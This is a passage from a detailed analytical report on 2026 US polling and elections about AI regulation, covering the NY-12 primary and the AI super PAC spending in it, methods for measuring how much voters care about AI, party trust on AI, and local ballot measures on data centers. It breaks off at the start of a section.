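|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support for Massachusetts provisions | 75% | 71% | 56% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 2.4 |
| Support SB 1047, wording by AIPI and Ball | 68% | 58% | 53% | 62.1% | 60.3% | 1.8 |
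| Government has done too little on AI, Annenberg | 77% | 72% | 53% | 68.8% | 65.7% | 3.1 |
| Government will not regulate business enough, Demand Progress | 65% | 47% | 25% | 50.2% | 45.2% | 5.0 |

The even mix seems a reasonable assumption because it gives a total within a point of Annenberg's actual 65%. In the swing districts, AIPI found that 77% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests, so party mix would make almost no difference there. The effect of party mix should also be smaller in New York and Illinois than in Massachusetts, because they are less Democratic.

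A three-point gap is hard to detect. If about two-thirds of people support a policy, a state poll and a national poll would each need about 1,900 respondents to bring the margin of error on the difference down to ±3 points. With a design effect like MassINC's, each would need about 3,400. Question wording makes a far larger difference, as the SB 1047 polls showed. Party cannot explain the highest state figures either, because even an all-Democratic electorate would reach only 77% on Annenberg's question.

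The calculation would be wrong if Massachusetts Democrats differ from Democrats elsewhere, perhaps because more of them have degrees or work in technology. Pollsters also define independents differently. Annenberg counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, which leaves a smaller and probably less political group of independents. These problems could shift the result by a few points either way, but the comparable state and national results show no sign of a large hidden difference.

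### State power, where the parties divide

The parties disagree more over whether states should be free to make their own AI laws than over whether anyone should regulate AI. National results on state AI laws vary widely with the poll's sponsor. *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), from the technology industry group TechNet, reported that 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development and 24% wanted states to set their own. Respondents had first learned about AI development laws, and they apparently could not answer "not sure", since the two figures add up to 100%. The Tech Oversight Project found that 57% supported states' ability to pass AI laws and 24% opposed it. In the Annenberg survey, a bare majority wanted the federal government to take the lead, which is compatible with letting states add their own rules.

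In Demand Progress's poll, the party gap grew as the questions changed. When asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. Later in the interview, respondents could choose between one national standard and a national minimum that states could exceed. Among Democrats, 61% chose the minimum. Among Republicans, 38% did, while 46% chose the single standard. Another question described a ban on state AI laws as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed, and 65% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans wanted the ban kept out of the annual defense bill. When Tavern asked whether Democrats should refuse to support the defense bill if it contained the ban, 71% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said yes.

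The questions differ in substance, so party labels may not be the only cause. They still suggest how AI could become an ordinary partisan issue, with voters taking their position from their party. Even then, Massachusetts might differ from the country much less than the parties differ from each other. For the 53-point party split over refusing to support the defense bill, the same calculation gives a gap of about seven points between Massachusetts and the country.

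## New York's 12th district: an election fought over AI regulation

Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and made AI regulation the center of his campaign. On June 23 he lost a close Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, after groups tied to rival parts of the AI industry had spent about $27 million for and against him. Unlike polls on AI bills, which only collect opinions, the primary required voters to choose between candidates.

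The district includes Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

### Two sponsors of the same AI law

Eight candidates were on the ballot to succeed Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring after representing the Upper West Side for more than three decades. Micah Lasher, a state Assembly member from the West Side, had endorsements from Governor Hochul and two former bosses, Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores, an Assembly member from the East Side, had been a data scientist at the data analytics company Palantir. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, had Nancy Pelosi's endorsement. George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic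 of Donald Trump, campaigned on removing him from office.

A voter who wanted strict rules for AI companies could reasonably have picked either Bores or Lasher. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* pointed out, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not. The primary could therefore test only whether voters would prefer the candidate who talked about AI most, although before the vote NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* had called it "one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI" that year.

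Bores did not campaign mainly on catastrophic risk. He told NOTUS that people would care because AI was already affecting their lives, giving the example of a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot. His proposals included a tax on companies' use of AI, child-safety measures, and transparency rules for large developers' safety tests.

### Two super PAC networks

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The network wants one national framework for AI and argues that lighter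 regulation will keep America ahead of China. In November 2025 it chose Bores as its first target, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him on being chosen.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Attacking one candidate is partly meant to frighten the others. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". The advertisements can do that even if they change few votes, and they don't have to be about AI. One from Think Big, a Leading the Future super PAC, ran during a televised debate in June and called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

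The other network belongs to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists its three super PACs, one supporting Democrats, one Republicans and one both. Anthropic had given the group $20 million by February 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that critics suggest Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business.

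Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, so the sources of its money are hard to trace. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC for Democrats, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which is compiled from federal filings. About 94% of that came from Public First's organizations. The tracker does not list Anthropic among the top donors, but Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee, gave $100,000.

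### Adding up the money

News reports gave different totals for spending on the race. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported $8 million against Bores and more than $18 million for him. Rogelberg put the spending for him at $19 million and attributed the whole $27 million to "two AI companies". That oversimplifies the funding, because Leading the Future's money came from Brockman and investors, and some of the support for Bores came from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. Campbell and Wuthmann reported more than $39 million in outside spending of all kinds.

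Most of the difference is money spent for and against Lasher. The table uses filings where possible. Larsen's figure comes from The American Prospect.

| Super PAC or donor | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | for Bores | $15.03 million | December 1 |
| Chris Larsen | his own | for Bores | $3.5 million | before the primary |
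| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee | for Bores | $0.58 million | June 4 |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | against Bores | $8.16 million | December 1 |
| Stand for New York PAC | Michael Bloomberg | for Lasher | $8.54 million | June 10 |
| Nuestro PAC | not shown in the filing | against Lasher | $2.01 million | June 10 |

These add up to about $38 million. Three of the rows only include amounts through early June, so the true total is somewhat higher, which is consistent with the figure of more than $39 million.

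Bloomberg gave his super PAC, Stand for New York PAC, $10 million, half of it in May, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The press often said that the PAC spent that amount on Lasher, but a later filing puts the spending at $8.54 million. Nuestro PAC (2026) reported its $2.01 million under Lasher's name, and the campaign finance page *Micah Charles Lasher* classes it as opposition spending. Bores said after his defeat that AI companies had spent "over $10 million" against him, which is about $2 million more than the filings show.

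The total for Jobs and Democracy PAC is the least certain. Politico counted roughly $12 million for the Public First network, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported $13 million. Later filings may explain the rise to $15 million, though some of it could be double counting. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists six digital advertising purchases of exactly $294,142 within three days, which may equally be duplicates or six real payments.

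On any of these figures, outside groups spent about twice as much supporting Bores as supporting Lasher. They spent more than $500 for each vote Bores received and a little over $200 for each of Lasher's. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows only $3.9 million for Bores by June 9, so about $11 million of the eventual total came in the last two weeks of the race.

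Employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI donated to Bores, so individual donors did not simply split by company. According to an early-June count by Transformer, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to him, worth $186,000, and OpenAI employees had made 21, worth $57,500. In February, Lasher had received a larger share of his donations from within the district than any of the other three candidates whose campaigns City & State (2026) compared.

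### Polls of the race

| Interviews, 2026 | Sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26–27 | Dream NYC | 605 likely voters | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| by early March | Leading the Future | not reported | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | not reported |
| by early March | Conway's campaign | not reported | 11% | not reported | 25% | not reported | not reported |
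| May 16–17 | PIX11, a television station | 425 likely voters | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| May 27–June 1 | AARP, which represents older Americans | 416 Democrats aged 50 or over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Result, June 23 | | | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% | |

Two articles attribute the February poll to different sponsors. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* names Dream NYC, while Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* names Public First Action and reports the same figures for Bores and Lasher. Those figures, Transformer's figures for Schlossberg and Conway, and Briefly's 30% undecided add up to exactly 100%, so both articles are almost certainly describing the same poll.

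Both AI networks wanted to show that their spending was working. Public First's poll had Bores in the lead despite nearly $2 million spent attacking him, while Leading the Future's had him third. A poll by Conway's campaign, which had no obvious reason to help Leading the Future, also put Bores at 11%. That makes the lower figure a little more believable, but it is hard to say more without the questions or the samples.

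Emerson College Polling's May poll for PIX11 found an effective tie, since the two-point lead was within the margin of error of about ±6 points. Men preferred Bores to Lasher by 27% to 19%, and women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. Both candidates had support in every age group.

The AARP poll comes closest to measuring how much AI mattered. Siena asked older Democrats which issue on a list was most important in deciding their vote. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, followed by prices at 9% and jobs at 8%. The questionnaire (AARP, 2026) did not include AI among its 11 issues or offer a "something else" option, so a voter who cared most about AI had to choose another issue or decline to answer. Still, about half of these voters chose threats to democracy, an issue on which all the main candidates broadly agreed. Their views matter because AARP expected people aged 50 and over to cast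 65% to 75% of the votes.

AARP also asked these older Democrats how candidates' positions would affect their votes. Of them, 92% were more likely to back a candidate who would make sure workers get their full Social Security payments, 79% one who supported unpaid family caregivers, and 76% one who would protect consumers from fraud. Beacon's 64% for a candidate who backed the RAISE Act looks less impressive by comparison. The two samples differ, but almost any popular promise does well on this kind of question.

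### How the vote divided

Late on election night, Lasher had 40,106 votes and Bores had 35,822, according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). The gap was 4,284 votes, so Bores would have won if 2,143 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had switched to him.

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) named the West Side of Manhattan first among the night's winners. A week earlier, West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) had noted that the West Side had recently won Manhattan races against the East Side. The neighborhood paper West Side Rag headlined its election-day report, *Scenes From an UWS Election Day* (Saltonstall, 2026), with a call to keep the seat with a West Side candidate. None of the three articles gives vote totals by neighborhood, so it is unclear how much of Lasher's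 lead came from his home side.

Bores had 48% of the support that went to the two leaders in Emerson's May poll, and 47% on election day. This suggests that the final $11 million of advertising did little to help him, or that it only cancelled out the campaigning against him. But only about 180 people in the poll had chosen one of the two, so the 48% has a margin of error of about ±7 points.

The AARP poll points the other way. Among voters aged 50 and over, Bores had only 40% of the combined support for the two leading candidates. If that age group cast 70% of the votes and didn't change their minds, he would have needed about 65% of the two-candidate vote among younger people to reach his final share. Emerson had found no age gap of that size, so Bores may well have gained among older voters in June, when most of the money arrived.

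### Did the attacks backfire?

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. This is plausible, because Bores was less famous than Schlossberg or Conway, and being singled out by billionaires gave him a story to tell voters. Izaguirre (2026), a reporter with no stake in the argument, also wrote in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that the spending seemed to have elevated his campaign.

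The timing fits the backlash explanation less well. By early March the attacks on Bores had cost $1.95 million, against $0.6 million for the AI groups' support, and two of the three polls put him at 11%. By early June the AI groups supporting him had spent more than Think Big, $5.5 million to $4.2 million. If those two polls were right, most of his rise came while his supporters were also spending heavily, so their advertising could explain it without any backlash. If the Dream NYC poll was right, he was already at 20% in February and still there in May. Lasher also rose a long way, though neither AI network had attacked him.

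Both sides had reasons to present the result in a favorable light. Brad Carson, a leader of Public First, told Politico that Bores's loss was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Before the vote, he had said that a very narrow loss would prove there was support for AI regulation, but had also warned against reading too much into the result. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future barely celebrated, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher wanted to stop data center construction.

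If Leading the Future has given up such attacks, politicians have less to fear from sponsoring AI bills. But the size of the opposing network's spending would explain this change even if no voter in Manhattan had cared about AI.

### Local ties, and money on every side

Micah Lasher could have won for reasons unrelated to AI. The congressman he hoped to replace had endorsed him. A volunteer for his campaign told Campbell and Wuthmann that he was knowledgeable, pragmatic and likely to be effective. In his victory speech, he said his two main aims in Congress were to revive the Democratic Party and to make it a real opposition to Trump. His campaign also published the message it wanted outside groups to spread, as candidates do because they are not allowed to coordinate with super PACs. The opening lines of that message mention Trump, immigration enforcement and the cost of living, but not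 AI.

Endorsements can't be the whole explanation, because Schlossberg finished a distant third despite having Pelosi's. National polling does suggest that AI was a minor issue for most people. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, according to Rogelberg, although no other issue had risen as much.

Some voters may instead have disliked AI money whichever candidate it helped. In the June debate, Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" by mentioning the company trying to defeat him but not Anthropic or Larsen. Schlossberg called Bores's regulatory plans "a dream come true" for technology companies. Bores answered that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won (City & State, 2026). On election night, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

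This reading would explain how a candidate with so much money behind him could lose in a party whose voters distrust technology companies, but only if voters minded AI money more than a former mayor's. Lasher had several million dollars in support from Bloomberg, so voters who objected to outside money in general had little reason to prefer him. Voters may have objected more to AI money, but no published poll of the race appears to have included the question.

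### What could separate the explanations

Bores's 35% does not show how many votes the AI issue gained or lost him. Without his AI record, he might have won 25%, in which case it gained him ten points, or he might have won 38% as an East Side politician with an ordinary campaign, in which case the attacks lost him three. Moore (2026) wrote in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that it is unclear whether the attention brought him closer to victory or further from it.

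A survey of people who voted would have helped, especially if it had asked them to explain their choice in their own words and then asked whether they knew that Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act. Interviewing the same people several times, in a panel survey, could have shown whether Bores gained support after the attacks began or after the supporting advertisements began. A campaign could also have sent mailers about AI to randomly chosen apartment buildings and compared opinion there with opinion in buildings that didn't receive them.

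Election returns could partly answer the question. If Bores did no better than Lasher in areas that neither had represented in the Assembly, local loyalty would look more important, though those areas may also differ in age and income. Even perfect data from this primary would show little about how Democrats would treat an opponent of AI rules, because the top two of the eight candidates had sponsored the same law and no serious candidate opposed AI regulation.

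### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran in November for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. It was San Francisco's first open House seat in nearly four decades (KQED, *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). His opponent, Connie Chan, was a fellow Democrat and a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Wiener led by 57% to 43% in the first results, with 29% of the votes counted (Gilman and Zhou, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*, 2026), and Chan conceded the next day.

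CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Pelosi had endorsed Chan. Two years earlier, she had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener had been a state senator for almost ten years and was at least as well known for his housing laws as for his work on AI, so his win was not necessarily a victory for AI regulation over its best-known Democratic critic. His record on AI could have decided votes only if voters saw a difference between him and Chan on the subject, and no pollster appears to have asked San Franciscans whether they did.

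Reporters paid less attention to AI in San Francisco than in Manhattan. The news site Mission Local tagged its election-night story with AI and campaign finance, but did not use those tags on its report of Chan's concession, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). Transformer's December figures list no spending for or against Wiener by Jobs and Democracy PAC or Think Big, the two AI super PACs that spent the most on Bores's race. Wiener's win suggests that a candidate can write AI safety laws and still be elected, even in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

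## The November 2026 midterms: did AI decide votes?

On November 3, 2026, voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, including Scott Wiener's, in midterm elections that went badly for Republicans. The share of people who treated AI as important ranged from 1% to 77% in national polls that year, mostly because pollsters measured importance in different ways.

### Five ways to measure salience

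In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters an open question about which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% of voters gave. This is a strict test, because voters had to bring up AI unprompted. The question is also an imperfect measure of what decides votes, since people may not need to hear more about an issue if they already know where the candidates stand on it.

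When respondents choose their top issue from a list, they see AI but have to rank it above everything else. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive House districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. Housing also got 1%, although it is the largest expense for many households. People worried about rent probably chose a broader economic issue, and people afraid of losing their jobs to AI could have done the same.

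Pollsters also decide which issues respondents can choose from. In February, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters which of eight issues would determine their midterm vote (*Questions*, 2026). AI was not one of the eight, so no one could choose it.

AI also came last in two other list questions. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organization launched by Alex Bores commissioned the poll and had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mills gives neither the sample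 size nor the exact question.

A third method is to have respondents rate each issue separately, which produces high ratings because they can call every issue important. Gallup asks how important each issue will be to a person's vote for Congress, from "extremely important" to "not that important". In October, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In May, Fox News found that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for government to address AI regulation, and 37% very urgent.

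The AP-NORC Center's October survey also let people name several issues. Of the adults interviewed, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%).

Pollsters can also ask how a candidate's position would affect people's votes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported in late September that 71% of registered voters "prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails". This has the same weakness as Beacon's question about candidates who backed the RAISE Act, because voters can easily like a position without changing their vote over it.

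| Method | Pollster | Interviews, 2026 | Sample | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Pew Research Center | July 6–12 | 2,779 registered voters | 3% at most |
| One choice from a list | Navigator Research | May 5–14 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | 1% |
| One choice, after voting | Cygnal | by November 10 | not reported | 1% |
| Several choices | AP-NORC | October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | 35% |
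| Separate rating | Gallup | October 1–19 | registered voters | 30% (data centers) |
| Separate rating | Fox News | May 15–18 | 1,002 registered voters | 77% (extremely or very urgent) |
| Preferred candidate | Quinnipiac | released September 29 | registered voters | 71% |

The fifth method is to look at how people vote. This avoids the problem of question wording, but a vote for a candidate reflects dozens of issues, as the Manhattan primary showed. A ballot measure on a single subject is easier to interpret.

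### Why 35% and 1% can both be right

In Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*, a September 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, about 58% said they usually consider several issues together when deciding how to vote. An issue can therefore matter to many voters without changing their votes, and it can also sway people who don't rank it first.

Suppose two voters each score candidates A and B on three issues and choose the one with the higher total.

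| | Economy | Health care | AI | Vote | Vote if AI didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | A by 3 | A by 2 | B by 1 | A | A |
| Second voter | A by 3 | B by 2 | B by 2 | B | A |

AI changed only the second person's vote, even though both voters could truthfully tell AP-NORC that AI was among their most important issues, and both would name the economy if they had to choose one.

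Neither 35% nor 1% is the share of votes that AI decided, but the true share is probably much closer to 1%. AI decides a vote only if it outweighs everything else and changes which candidate the voter chooses. Many voters also had a strong reason to ignore differences between candidates. In July, 42% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that their vote for Congress would be a vote against Trump, and 22% said it would be a vote for him.

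Cygnal's 1% is more useful as a rough upper limit on the share of voters who chose a candidate on AI alone, since those voters should have picked AI from the list. If they would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates, AI could have moved the margin by at most one point, and only if they all backed the same candidate. The limit doesn't cover people who would have voted on AI if their candidates had differed on it.

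### No ranking for the four states

No exit poll or state poll appears to show where AI ranked among voters' reasons for their choices in California, New York, Illinois or Massachusetts. The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey of the election, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Nationally, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, PBS News reported on election day. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

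Ranking AI among voters' concerns within a state would be hard even with a survey of that size. Split equally among the states, 80,000 interviews would be 1,600 per state. If 1% of those voters named AI, that would be 16 people, enough to show that AI mattered less than the economy but too few to rank it against other minor issues.

The closest evidence is from California. When PPIC asked in May about the state's most important issue, AI was not among the answers it recorded. That question was about the state's problems, so the answers can't show what decided votes in November.

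Separate ratings would be especially hard to interpret in a deep-blue state. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. A California poll might therefore show an unusually high rating for AI just because respondents would rate almost every issue highly. AI's rank among the issues would be more informative.

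### Which party do voters trust on AI?

An issue can help one party beat the other only if voters associate it with one of them. In September 2026, pollsters disagreed about which party voters associated with AI.

Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll preferred Republicans to Democrats on handling AI, 42% to 40%. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration.

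Rasmussen Reports interviewed 1,074 likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20, just after the Times published its poll. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* called the Democrats' advantage on the issue "significant", but its public summary didn't give the size. Rasmussen has a reputation for results that lean Republican, so its methods are unlikely to explain a Democratic lead.

Quinnipiac also put Democrats ahead, by 13 points. Its figures for seven issues show how unusual AI was.

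| Which party would do a better job? | Democrats | Republicans | No difference or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Economy | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Artificial intelligence | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Nearly three in ten voters chose neither party on AI, about three times as many as on the economy. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI is almost the same as their 12-point lead in the same poll on which party should control the House. Some voters with no view of either party's AI policy may have named the party they already planned to vote for.

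Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference between the Times and Quinnipiac results, a two-point Republican lead and a 13-point Democratic lead. If each pollster interviewed about 1,000 people, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±8 points before weighting.

Respondents may have understood the question differently, since "handling" AI could mean restraining the companies or staying ahead of China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The same person might trust Republicans more when thinking about China and Democrats more after a question about safety. Rasmussen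 also asked whether government should regulate AI, and 64% said it should. If that question came first, it could have helped Democrats.

The conflict suggests that neither party has a settled image on AI. According to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*, 51% of Americans in Pew's July survey agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy. Rothschild said that Trump was enthusiastic about rapid development, other Republicans were more cautious, and Democrats lacked a common plan. In the Times poll, Democrats led by 32 points among people under 30, and Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

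In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7, most voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes this finding without percentages, sample size or question wording. The finding doesn't establish that AI decided votes, because it doesn't show how much voters cared about the issue. Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress, so Democrats might have expected to benefit, but criticism of Congress can include Democrats.

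Opinions on AI were only loosely tied to a party in Quinnipiac's results. While 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, 42% thought Democrats would do a better job on AI, so at least 29% wanted the guardrails but did not think Democrats would do better. A Democratic candidate could not count on those voters' support just by promising tougher rules.

### Forty-one local votes on data centers

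On the same day as the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests on data centers, and the side against development won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 successful measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. In another 13 contests, voters rejected proposals to support or ease construction.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development, including data centers. A Bloomberg headline quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) described Harwood as the only town to vote "in favor of data centers". That is too strong, because some voters may have disliked the extra procedure without wanting a data center.

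Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Opponents of development won all seven contests in Illinois, though some were only advisory. Bonatesta also lists a full ban in California, so at least eight of the contests were in deep-blue states. Most of the others she describes were in states that Trump won in 2024, including Ohio, Kansas and Florida.

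Bonatesta and Trapnell agree on who won in Ohio but differ slightly on how strict the measures were. Bonatesta lists three full bans and eight partial ones, while Trapnell names five towns that approved outright bans and four that banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power. They may have classified some measures differently.

This is good evidence that a concrete local harm can get people to act, because someone had to write each measure and get it onto the ballot. In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* found only five local data center measures planned for all of 2026, one of which would have allowed development. By November, there were 41 on the ballot on a single day.

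Voters' reasons were mostly local as well. Trapnell mentions the data centers' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. Betz (2026) adds local control (*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), and Mahoney (2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

Opposition to data centers may reflect more than local harm. In Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?*, a pre-election poll, 44% of voters expected new AI data centers to have a negative effect on the country and 19% a positive one. Opposition had grown most among suburban women, Midwesterners and people aged 30 to 54, not among the voters closest to construction. Buchanan said people in Cygnal's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and that some wondered whether the centers would increase surveillance. Nathaniel Persily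 of Stanford Law School told the Newsweek webinar that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but he warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.

The 40-to-1 count also makes opposition look more one-sided than it was, because a town that votes 55% to 45% counts the same as one that votes 90% to 10%. In Quinnipiac's September survey of adults, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, EconoTimes reported. With a national majority that large, opponents should win almost everywhere. The 41 places were also not a random sample, since towns are more likely to vote on data centers where somebody has already proposed one or organized against it.

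None of the contests was a vote on catastrophic risk. A ban on a data center in Ohio does not require anyone to test a frontier model, and an AI developer can train the same model in another state. Many data centers have little to do with frontier models.

In a CNBC poll, Trump's "MAGA" supporters were more favorable to AI development than to data centers near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it. Among all voters, 63% did not want one nearby and 13% did.

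Opposition to AI also took this form because local governments usually control land use, which lets residents vote on a building. They cannot realistically vote in a town election on a developer's safety plan, and Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models. The lack of local votes on catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about it.

### The case that AI is becoming a voting issue

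Concern about AI's side effects rose quickly in the year before the midterms. In *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, which matters for deep-blue states. Cygnal found that awareness of data centers had risen sharply since May. Before the Manhattan primary, Blue Rose Research ranked AI near the bottom of its list of issues but found that it had risen more than any other.

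Some politicians behaved as though voters cared. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who had lost his Senate seat in 2024 after a cryptocurrency super PAC opposed him, made data centers central to his campaign to return. Trapnell reports that Brown, who won, called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In a Bowling Green State University poll that October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of data centers as the election approached.

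This is better evidence of what politicians believed than of what won votes. Brown ran in a good year for Democrats and might have won even if he hadn't mentioned data centers. Abbott and Shapiro moved in the same direction, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

AI could also be affecting votes that pollsters attribute to something else. Mamo said young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to the careers they were starting. One of them could name jobs or the economy as the reason for their vote, and AI's influence wouldn't appear in a ranking of separate issues. This is the most serious reason to doubt the 1% figures, though no pollster appears to have measured how many voters who cite jobs or the economy have AI in mind.

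The next presidential election may be a better test, because candidates will have had time to take clear positions. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, for the Rainey Center, describes a survey in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined AI with jobs and asked only about having a plan, so the result doesn't mean that 81% of voters will choose a president based on AI. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, said in the webinar that "we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles".

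### The case that it is not

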